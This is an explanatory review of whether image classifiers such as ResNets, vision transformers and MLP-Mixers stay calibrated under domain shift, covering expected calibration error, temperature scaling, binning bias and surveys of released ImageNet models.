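# Do Better-Generalising Image Classifiers Stay Calibrated Under Domain Shift?

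## Calibration, domain shift and the classifiers being compared

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and their accuracy usually falls when the images change between training and use, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner or fog settles on a road. Such a change is a domain shift if the classes stay the same, though many papers call it distribution shift or dataset shift.

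Some network designs lose less accuracy than others under domain shift. This does not guarantee that their confidence stays in line with their accuracy, which has to be tested by experiment. Researchers also disagree about whether larger networks are worse calibrated than smaller ones, as several have reported.

A loss of accuracy does more harm when confidence doesn't fall with it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes low-confidence images to a physician. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, and the classifier is right on 90% of images and usually reports a confidence near 0.9. A new scanner then cuts its accuracy to 60%. If confidence drops to about 0.6, the physician sees the difficult images. If it stays at 0.9, four in ten diagnoses are wrong and the output gives no warning. *On Calibration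 of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network's predictions are uncertain. The car can do this only if the network's confidence reflects how likely its predictions are to be correct.

Published results conflict. Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as networks grew deeper and wider. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that some of the newest and most accurate were among the best calibrated, including under domain shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then reported that even newer models are underconfident on ordinary images. These studies use different networks, test images and adjustments, so their disagreement is hard to interpret without knowing those details.

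### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This condition is called top-label calibration because it concerns only the top-ranked class. A stricter version also covers the probabilities of all other classes. For example, among images to which the classifier gives "strawberry" a probability of 0.3, about 30% should be strawberries, even when another class ranks higher. Minderer and colleagues choose the top-label version because it is more practical, though weaker, and most of the literature does the same.

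A finite test set never holds enough images at exactly one confidence value to check the condition directly. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the absolute differences, with each bin weighted by the number of images in it:

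$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of images in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. An example with 100 images shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
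| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. For comparison, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.055 for a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet, the standard benchmark in this field.

ECE is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. The confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set, is positive for an overconfident classifier and negative for an underconfident one. In the example, mean confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.69, so the gap is +0.07. This is smaller than the ECE because the third group is underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence in the rest. The gap's absolute value never exceeds the ECE.

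The sign of the gap matters a good deal under domain shift. If a classifier has a gap of −0.07 on ordinary images, and a shift lowers its accuracy by seven points without changing its confidence, the gap closes to zero and the ECE may well improve. A lower ECE under shift can therefore mean that the network's confidence has adjusted to the harder images, or only that its accuracy has fallen to match its confidence.

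ECE estimates depend on how predictions are binned, and papers bin them differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, and Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of images. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, and all such estimates have some statistical bias.

A low ECE is also weak evidence that a classifier is useful. A classifier that was right on 69 of the 100 images and reported a confidence of 0.69 on every one would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help to pick out the 31 errors. Most studies therefore also report at least one measure that depends on both calibration and accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), summed over the classes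 and averaged over the images. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Lower is better for both. If we compute the squared difference for the top-ranked class alone, the classifier in the table scores 0.210 and the one that always reports 0.69 scores 0.214, so the better calibrated classifier scores slightly worse.

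### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration consists of confidence that is too high or too low across the board, and a very simple correction removes most of it. Before a network outputs probabilities it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. Temperature scaling divides all of these scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, so that the confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

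Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. For three classes with scores 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at $T = 1$, 0.51 at $T = 2$ and 0.87 at $T = 0.5$. The confidence approaches $1/K$ as $T$ approaches infinity, and it approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero if a single class has the highest score.

Researchers fit $T$ by minimising NLL on held-out labelled images. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that a single value of $T$ minimises NLL as long as the network misclassifies at least one of these images. If it classifies them all correctly, NLL keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero, so the procedure pushes confidence towards 100%. This is a real danger when the held-out set is very small, because the network may classify every image correctly by luck.

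Temperature scaling can change the network's confidence but not which class it ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. It also cannot raise confidence on some images while lowering it on others. In the 100-image example, a temperature above 1 would lower confidence in the two overconfident groups, but also in the third group, where confidence is already too low. More flexible corrections exist, but Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among methods that multiply the scores by a matrix and add constants, only temperature scaling never changes a prediction.

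The correction works well on images like those used to fit it. For the 152-layer residual network above, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.055 to 0.019. They assumed that the held-out images and the test images come from the same source, which is false by definition under domain shift. Any such adjustment to a trained network's probabilities is called recalibration, and studies differ on whether they compare networks before or after it. Minderer and colleagues do both, because two networks may differ only in average confidence, which adjusting a single number can correct, and this difference can hide others that such an adjustment can't correct.

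### How the four architectures process an image

All the networks here output one score per class. They differ mainly in how they combine information from different parts of the picture.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet. It is a convolutional network, which means that its layers slide small grids of learned weights, mostly 3 × 3, across the image to pick up local patterns. The first steps reduce a 224 × 224 pixel image to a grid of 56 × 56 positions. Four stages of layers follow, and each stage after the first halves the number of positions per side and stores more numbers (channels) at each position. Within a stage, the layers form blocks of two or three. A shortcut adds the block's input $x$ to its output, giving $F(x) + x$, so the block only has to learn a correction. After the last stage, the network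 averages over the remaining 7 × 7 positions and computes the class scores from the averages. The shortcuts made very deep networks workable. Without them, a 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%); with them, the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), adapting a design from language processing. The model cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches in a 224 × 224 image. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned marker of position, and places an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers, each with two operations. Self-attention updates each vector with information from all the vectors, using weights that depend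 on their contents. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), here two fully connected layers with a nonlinear function between them, then transforms each vector separately. The model makes its prediction from the final state of the class token. Since almost nothing in this design favours neighbouring pixels over distant ones, a ViT must learn spatial relations that are built into a ResNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation, but matched or outperformed ResNets after pretraining on 14 to 300 million images.

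The MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) drops attention as well. It arranges the patch vectors in a table with one row per patch and one column per channel; for a mid-sized Mixer, the table has 196 rows and 768 columns. Each layer applies two MLPs in turn. One runs down each column, mixing information between places in the image, and the other runs along each row, mixing the channels at a single place. All columns share one set of weights, and all rows share another. The network has shortcuts like those of a ResNet and finishes by averaging over the patches. A Mixer trained on ImageNet alone reached 76.4% accuracy, three points below the matching ViT, and showed clearer signs of overfitting. Pretraining on 300 million images closed most of that gap for the largest models.

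ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) developed in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* by changing a ResNet step by step towards the layout of a transformer. It divides the picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, then processes them in four stages of decreasing resolution, as a ResNet does. Each block begins with a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution, which filters every channel separately. The block then normalises the result, expands the number of channels fourfold, applies a single nonlinear function, shrinks the channels back and adds its original input. The depthwise convolution is the only step in the block that combines different positions (*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, 2025). The later ConvNeXt V2 adds one more normalisation step.

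Before changing the architecture, Liu and colleagues retrained a standard 50-layer ResNet with the methods usually used for transformers, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. These methods included label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class somewhat below 100%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images together with their labels. Both train a network to be less than fully certain, so they probably affect its confidence. The differences between a published ResNet and a published ConvNeXt may therefore be partly due to how they were trained.

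Each design also comes in several sizes, and networks that share a design and differ mainly in size form a model family. The ResNets of He and colleagues range from 18 to 152 layers, the original ViTs from 86 to 632 million parameters, and the Mixers from 18 to 431 million parameters. Capacity, meaning depth, width or parameter count, is easy to vary within a family, but across families it tends to change together with the architecture and the pretraining data.

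### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web. The name usually refers to ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1,000 classes. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The labels of the official test set are not public, so researchers report results on the validation images. The full collection, ImageNet-21K, has about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, and researchers use it mainly for pretraining. Several research groups have built further test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the images.

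ImageNetV2 is the mildest of these. Its makers repeated the original collection process as closely as they could and gathered about 10,000 new images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The pictures come from the same photo-sharing site and period as the originals, according to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022). Accuracy still dropped, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new ones.

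*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of validation images that software has degraded with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts such as compression. The standard benchmark has 15 corruptions at five severities each, which gives 75 test sets. Many studies, including the one by Hekler and colleagues, use 19 corruptions and so have 95 test sets. Every corrupted image has a clean version with the same label, so this is the one benchmark where the strength of the shift varies while the objects stay fixed. However, the corruptions are artificial, and a network's behaviour under added noise may not predict its behaviour with a new camera or in a new country.

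ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, cartoons and sculptures. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to exclude such images and accept only photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) explains that the set is limited to 200 classes because artists draw some objects, such as strawberries, more often than others, such as radiators, and because nobody can reliably tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. The shift is severe. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that a standard 50-layer ResNet classifies only 36.1% of these images correctly. Researchers commonly ignore the other 800 ImageNet classes when they score this set, which changes confidence as well as accuracy.

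ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs, again from 200 classes, selected because people recognise them but a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Closely related networks probably share some of the ResNet-50's disadvantage, so a transformer's lead over a ResNet on ImageNet-A overstates its lead on difficult images in general. Calibration results on this set need the same caution, because a network that is wrong on nearly every image is overconfident at almost any level of confidence. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes. It resembles part of ImageNet-R, which includes line drawings from an earlier collection.

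In all five sets the correct answer is on the classifier's list, but other test sets show classes that the network never learned. ImageNet-O, for instance, contains 200 categories that *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) describes as absent from ImageNet-1K. Every prediction on such an image is wrong, so the confidence gap equals the mean confidence. No classifier of this type can be calibrated on these images, because the highest of its 1,000 probabilities cannot be lower than 0.001. The sensible test is whether low confidence distinguishes these images from familiar ones. The two problems are easy to confuse because papers on calibration use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for shifted images of known classes, and "in-distribution" for images that resemble the training data, while papers on detection use OOD for unknown classes. Subtype shift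 falls between the two, since the test images show new kinds of a known class, such as dog breeds missing from the training set. "Dog" is still the right answer, so calibration is still meaningful.

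## What theory and measurement imply about accuracy and calibration

Part of the relation between accuracy and calibration follows from their definitions alone. The definitions explain why a network that keeps its accuracy under domain shift tends to look better calibrated, and why a low ECE on shifted images can be misleading.

### A lower bound on ECE

As noted above, the ECE is never smaller than the absolute confidence gap. This follows from the triangle inequality: a sum of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum, so

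$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{accuracy}-\text{mean confidence}\bigr|.$$

The two sides are equal when all the bins are overconfident or all are underconfident. Otherwise overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel in the gap but not in the ECE, as in the 100-image example.

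Suppose a shift lowers accuracy by $\Delta_a$ and mean confidence by $\Delta_c$. Then

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + (\Delta_a - \Delta_c).$$

If confidence falls less than accuracy, the gap rises, and a network that was already overconfident becomes more so. The ECE must be at least as large as the new gap. If two networks' confidence falls by 60% of the accuracy they lose, a network that loses 20 points of accuracy becomes 8 points more overconfident, while one that loses 10 points becomes only 4 points more overconfident.

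Accuracy also limits how overconfident a network can be. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the error rate. A network that classifies 70% of the shifted images correctly can be overconfident by at most 0.30, but at 40% accuracy the limit is 0.60. Random noise in a network's outputs makes both accuracy and calibration worse, which Minderer and colleagues give as another reason to expect the two to go together.

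This is only a tendency, because networks may differ in how closely their confidence follows their accuracy. A network that loses 10 points of accuracy without any fall in confidence gains 10 points of overconfidence, more than the network above gained when it lost 20 points of accuracy. Higher accuracy also leaves more room for underconfidence. A classifier that is right on 90% of images can report a mean confidence of 0.6 and so be underconfident by 0.30, which is impossible for one that is right on 20%. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the more robust architectures are better calibrated under shift.

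### Two networks with the same change in their gap

The ECE on shifted images is easy to misread. The table shows two hypothetical networks, A and B, on ordinary and shifted images.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, shifted | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.12 | 0.12 |
| B, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
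| B, shifted | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Both signed confidence gaps rise by 0.07, but A's absolute gap more than doubles while B's shrinks to less than a quarter of its original size. If each network errs in the same direction in every bin, its ECE equals its absolute gap. A's ECE on the shifted images is then six times B's, so B looks better calibrated.

B's confidence adapted less than A's. A's accuracy fell 20 points and its confidence fell 13, or 65% as much. B's accuracy fell 16 points and its confidence fell 9, or 56% as much. B's confidence ends close to its accuracy because B started out underconfident, and a somewhat stronger shift would have made it overconfident. Minderer and colleagues saw ECE fall under shift in this way in one family of underconfident networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

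So we cannot tell from ECE on shifted data alone how well confidence tracked accuracy. We need the signed gap on both sets of images. The shifted ECE does indicate how far to trust the stated confidence on images like these, so a user who expected exactly this shift would be right to prefer B, but most users don't know in advance how strong the shift will be.

Temperature scaling on ordinary images would remove most of B's initial advantage by lowering A's confidence and raising B's until both gaps between confidence and accuracy were close to zero. The comparison would then be fairer but still not exact, because changing the temperature also changes how much confidence falls when the images get harder.

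### Overfitting as a common cause

Accuracy and calibration might also go together because the same thing damages both. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, propose overfitting as that common cause. They start from a decomposition of the ECE on test images:

$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} + \bigl|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\bigr|.$$

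Training ECE is the same measure computed on the images that the network learned from. The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality is pure arithmetic and holds for any classifier, so the substance lies in two empirical claims about its terms. One is that training ECE is close to zero for most networks trained with the usual loss, cross-entropy (the NLL on the training images), even while they still misclassify many of those images. The other is a bound on the remaining term:

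$$\bigl|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\text{test error} - \text{training error}\bigr|.$$

Theory and measurement together imply that test ECE is at most about the gap between test and training error. A network with 8% training error and 12% test error should therefore have a test ECE of no more than about 0.04.

Carrell and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-5m, a set of several million small synthetic images. Most of their tests used only the classes "car" and "truck". They trained ResNets, ViTs, MLP-Mixers and three kinds of older convolutional network from scratch, without data augmentation. The networks trained either on 100 passes through the same 10,000 images or on fresh images throughout.

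During the first thousand or so training steps, a small ViT in the repeated-images condition had an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was still above 20%. After that, the test error continued to fall, but the test ECE began to rise as the network put most of its predictions at 0.9 confidence or higher. By step 4,032, the training ECE was approaching zero and the test ECE was close to the test error, which is the ceiling described above. A network that assigns nearly 100% confidence to every prediction is overconfident by almost its whole error rate.

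Among eight networks trained repeatedly on sets of 500 to 10,000 images, test ECE rose almost linearly with test error, but with fresh images it stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. In these experiments, less accurate networks were worse calibrated only where they had overfitted. This suggests that larger networks might be worse calibrated because they can fit a fixed training set more completely, and that the effect should weaken as the training set grows.

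Carrell and colleagues present both claims as regularities whose scope is unknown, and later work has qualified the one about training ECE. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked a small network with two hidden layers as it trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its training ECE rose partway through training and later fell. With the Muon optimiser, training ECE dropped to nearly zero while test ECE stayed high.

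Morosini and colleagues explain the difference by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Larger margins continue to lower the cross-entropy loss after the network has classified every training image correctly, so the network's confidence on those images rises towards 1 and matches its accuracy. A misclassified test image has a negative margin, and no training signal corrects it. Larger scores can then make the network more confident in its mistake.

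The bound is of little use for underconfident networks. Label smoothing and Mixup, which discourage full certainty, probably leave a network underconfident on its training images too. A network with 99% training accuracy, 95% test accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.80 on both sets has an error gap of 0.04, but its test ECE is at least 0.15 because the training term is no longer small.

The result also doesn't cover domain shift, because Carrell and colleagues drew their test images from the same source as their training images. On drawings or foggy photographs, the decomposition would still hold, but the bound by the error gap would need to be tested again. Even if the bound held, it might not be very informative. When training error and training ECE are both close to zero, it reduces to the claim that test ECE does not exceed test error, which is automatically true of any classifier that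 is overconfident in every bin. For a network that misclassifies 60% of a set of drawings, the bound would allow any ECE up to 0.60.

### Calibration across several domains

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, work in the opposite direction, asking what calibration can tell us about generalisation. Their answer depends on having several training domains. A classifier might give some patients a 0.9 probability of illness when 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. Because of this difference, the classifier probably relies on something that varies between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. Wald and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

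Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability that the label $Y$ is 1. Calibration on every training domain $e$ means that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\; E=e] = \alpha$$

for every output $\alpha$ that occurs in that domain. It follows directly that a given output carries the same meaning in all the training domains. The reverse nearly holds as well. If an output has the same meaning everywhere, a single correction function can calibrate the classifier on all the training domains at once without increasing its squared error on any of them.

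To say anything about domains that the classifier has not seen, Wald and colleagues need much stronger assumptions. Their theorem on classification requires all of the following:

- The label is binary, with the same probability of being 1 in every domain.
- Given the label, the input features follow normal distributions. Some features have the same distribution in every domain. The others, $d$ in number, are spurious, and their means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_i$ change from domain to domain.
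- The classifier is linear: it computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant and passes the result through an invertible function.
- There are more than $2d$ training domains, and they are in general position, which means that for every non-zero vector $x$ the vectors $(\Sigma_i x + \mu_i,\, 1)$ span $d+1$ dimensions. Almost every choice of domains satisfies this.
- The classifier is exactly calibrated on each of these domains.

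Under these conditions, the classifier gives every spurious feature zero weight and stays calibrated on any new domain of the same type.

A single spurious feature shows why the number of domains matters. Suppose that in domain $i$ the feature has mean $\mu_i$ for positive cases and $-\mu_i$ for negative ones, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and that the classifier gives it weight $w$. After a suitable rescaling of the weights, calibration requires $w^2\sigma_i^2 - w\mu_i$ to have the same value in every domain. With two domains, a classifier can use the spurious feature and still be calibrated on both, by giving it the non-zero weight $w = (\mu_1-\mu_2)/(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)$. With a third domain, a non-zero weight can meet the requirement only by coincidence.

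A companion theorem covers linear regression in which some features cause the outcome and their distribution also shifts. It again assumes normal distributions, enough sufficiently varied domains, and calibration on all of them. Under these assumptions, the regression gives the causal features their true coefficients and the spurious features coefficients of zero. The framework behind both theorems assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the domain does not affect the label directly.

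Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that always predicts the overall rate of illness is calibrated on every domain where that rate holds, and it avoids spurious features only by ignoring all features. Wald and colleagues therefore combine calibration with an ordinary measure of accuracy when they train.

In experiments, they fine-tuned the last layers of trained networks with a penalty on the calibration error in each domain. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, mean accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8% for a network with standard training. On a set of satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. The satellite result is more reliable, because the original Camelyon17 accuracies had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs. The fine-tuning also used validation images that the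 original training did not use, which may explain some of the improvement.

Wald and colleagues treat their theorems as motivation for their method, because real networks are not linear and no finite data set can establish exact calibration. Their results also do not carry over to a typical ImageNet classifier, because its developers check calibration on only one domain, the ImageNet validation images. A classifier can have a low ECE on those images and still rely heavily on spurious features.

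### Two biases in measured ECE

The arguments so far concern the true ECE, but researchers have to estimate it from a finite test set, and the estimate has two opposing biases.

Binning lowers the estimate of calibration error, and wider bins lower it more, because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel. If a classifier is overconfident by 0.1 on half of the images in a bin and underconfident by 0.1 on the other half, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. By the triangle inequality, averaging before taking absolute values can only reduce the total.

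The limited number of images in each bin raises the ECE estimate. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated in a bin of 400 images, with a true accuracy of 0.80. The measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.02, so it will typically differ from 0.80 by about 0.016. ECE counts differences in either direction as miscalibration, so they don't cancel across bins. Minderer and colleagues had 400 images per bin on ImageNet, with 40,000 images in 100 bins. ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images, or 100 per bin, and accuracy there is lower. At a true accuracy of 0.60, the typical difference would be about 0.039.

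*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) proves for binary classification that both biases exist and have these signs. The binned ECE is therefore, on average, neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error.

The upward bias matters most here because it depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues derive it for the squared difference between accuracy and confidence in a bin, which is easier to analyse than the absolute difference in the usual ECE. Let $A$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, let $C$ be the confidence, and let $n_i$ be the number of images in bin $i$. The expected square of the measured difference equals the square of the true difference plus the variance of the measurement, so the bias is

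$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr),$$

where all the terms refer to images in that bin. If the true accuracy in the bin is $\alpha_i$, then $\mathbb{V}[A] = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$. This is 0.24 at an accuracy of 0.60 but only 0.0475 at 0.95. The covariance is $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the mean confidence of the correct predictions minus that of the wrong ones. It reduces the bias further for a network whose confidence separates the two within the bin. As long as $\delta_i$ is below one half, which is nearly certain in a narrow bin, the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

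A less accurate network thus has a larger upward bias in its measured ECE, and the bias grows with the number of bins because each bin holds fewer images. This can make the better-calibrated of two networks appear worse. For example, suppose two hypothetical networks are tested on 40,000 images. Network P has an accuracy of 0.75 and a true difference between accuracy and confidence of 0.010 in every bin, while network Q has an accuracy of 0.85 and a true difference of 0.015. For simplicity, accuracy is the same in every bin and confidence does not vary within a bin. The table gives the square root of the expected squared measured difference.

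| Number of bins | Images per bin | Network P (accuracy 0.75) | Network Q (accuracy 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,667 | 0.0131 | 0.0165 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.0238 | 0.0233 |
| 500 | 80 | 0.0494 | 0.0426 |

P is better calibrated than Q, and it looks better with 15 bins. With 100 bins the two look almost equal, and with 500 bins Q looks clearly better.

Minderer and colleagues found such a reversal in real networks. They compared BiT models, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections, that differed in size, amount of pretraining data and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE on ImageNet was almost a linear function of classification error, but whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. The same networks and images could therefore be used to report that more accurate ResNets are better or worse calibrated. Temperature scaling makes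 the problem more visible because it removes much of the true miscalibration, and the remaining ECE (roughly 0.02 to 0.03 in several of these networks) is no larger than the bias can be.

### Guarding against these errors

A better choice of bins reduces the problem. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the number of bins that gives the lowest bias grows with the size of the test set. In Futami and Fujisawa's analysis, the best number grows with the cube root of the number of test images, and the error bound shrinks at the same rate. With eight times as many images, the best number of bins would therefore double, but the bound would only halve.

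The measured calibration error also depends on how the images are divided into bins. Modern networks are confident about most images, so equal-width bins put most of the test set in the last few bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that bins with equal numbers of images have a lower bias. It also reviews alternatives such as ECEsweep, which uses as many of these equal-count bins as it can while the measured accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next.

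No choice of bins fully removes the bias, so Minderer and colleagues repeated their main analyses with other numbers of bins, binning schemes and versions of ECE. They also looked at accuracy and calibration jointly to find the Pareto-optimal networks, those for which no other network in the comparison is both more accurate and better calibrated. The ranking by ECE alone sometimes changed between versions, but the Pareto-optimal set rarely did, because networks that swapped places usually differed considerably in accuracy. Their comparison of families is therefore more secure than any claim about the slope within one family.

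Minderer and colleagues also used NLL and the Brier score, which need no bins. Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts each score from classification error and examined how far each network fell above or below it. The relations between the families were largely the same as with ECE.

These scores also show when a classifier gets a near-zero ECE by reporting the same confidence on every image, like the one described earlier. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took a widely used ViT with 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet and replaced its confidence on every image with one constant, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images.

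| Version of the ViT | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant is the best of the three by accuracy and ECE but the worst by NLL and the Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend that researchers always report NLL or the Brier score beside ECE. The constant would also be miscalibrated under domain shift, because its confidence would stay at about 0.85 however far accuracy fell, and each point of lost accuracy would add a point of overconfidence.

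## Surveys of released ImageNet models: Mixers, transformers and residual networks

Most of the evidence on how these architectures compare comes from surveys of released models. Researchers download networks that other groups trained and published, run them on the same test images and compare the results. This takes much less computation than training the networks again, and it tests the models that people use. Minderer and colleagues conducted the main survey of the models available in 2021.

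### Eight model families in 2021

The survey's released data cover 180 models from 16 families. They include each model's results on 79 image sets: the ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the 75 sets of ImageNet-C. The published analysis concentrates on 28 networks from eight families.

| Family | Design | Training before ImageNet | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled collections | 5 |
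| MLP-Mixer | MLPs only | 300 million labelled images (2.5 billion for one network) | 4 |
| BiT | ResNet | Large labelled collections | 5 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Variant of the ResNet | Social media images, with hashtags as labels | 4 |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels | 3 |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | Convolutional network | Self-training on images that another network labelled | 4 |
| CLIP | ResNet or ViT | Images paired with text | 2 |
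| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | None | 1 |

All of these networks except CLIP also learned from the ImageNet training images. CLIP matches each picture against the class names, so it needs no examples of the classes. Minderer and colleagues fitted one temperature per network on 10,000 of the validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000 with 100 bins of equal size. They removed the corrupted copies of the 10,000 fitting images from ImageNet-C. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they kept only the scores for the 200 classes that occur in each dataset.

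ECE on clean images ranged from roughly 0.01 to 0.09 before temperature scaling. The ViTs, Mixers and BiTs were accurate and well calibrated compared with AlexNet and with the 152-layer ResNet, whose ECE Guo and colleagues had measured at 0.055. The three families overlapped, so the unscaled results gave no ranking among them.

Temperature scaling narrowed the range of ECE to roughly 0.01 to 0.05 and separated the families. At a given accuracy, ViTs and Mixers had a lower ECE than BiTs, which had a lower ECE than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL networks. The smallest ViT had an ECE of 0.010 at 80.6% accuracy and the largest had 0.017 at 88.2%, while two BiTs pretrained on 300 million images had 0.019 and 0.024. One ResNeXt-WSL network was three percentage points more accurate than the smallest ViT, but its ECE was 0.03 higher. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy.

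Binning bias can be at least as large as a difference of 0.01 between two families, but the ranking is credible because, as noted above, other measures gave largely the same ranking.

### The same families under domain shift

On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell and ECE generally rose as the corruptions became more severe. ECE rose more slowly for the Mixers and ViTs than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, the larger networks kept their calibration better than the smaller ones, although they were slightly worse calibrated on clean images.

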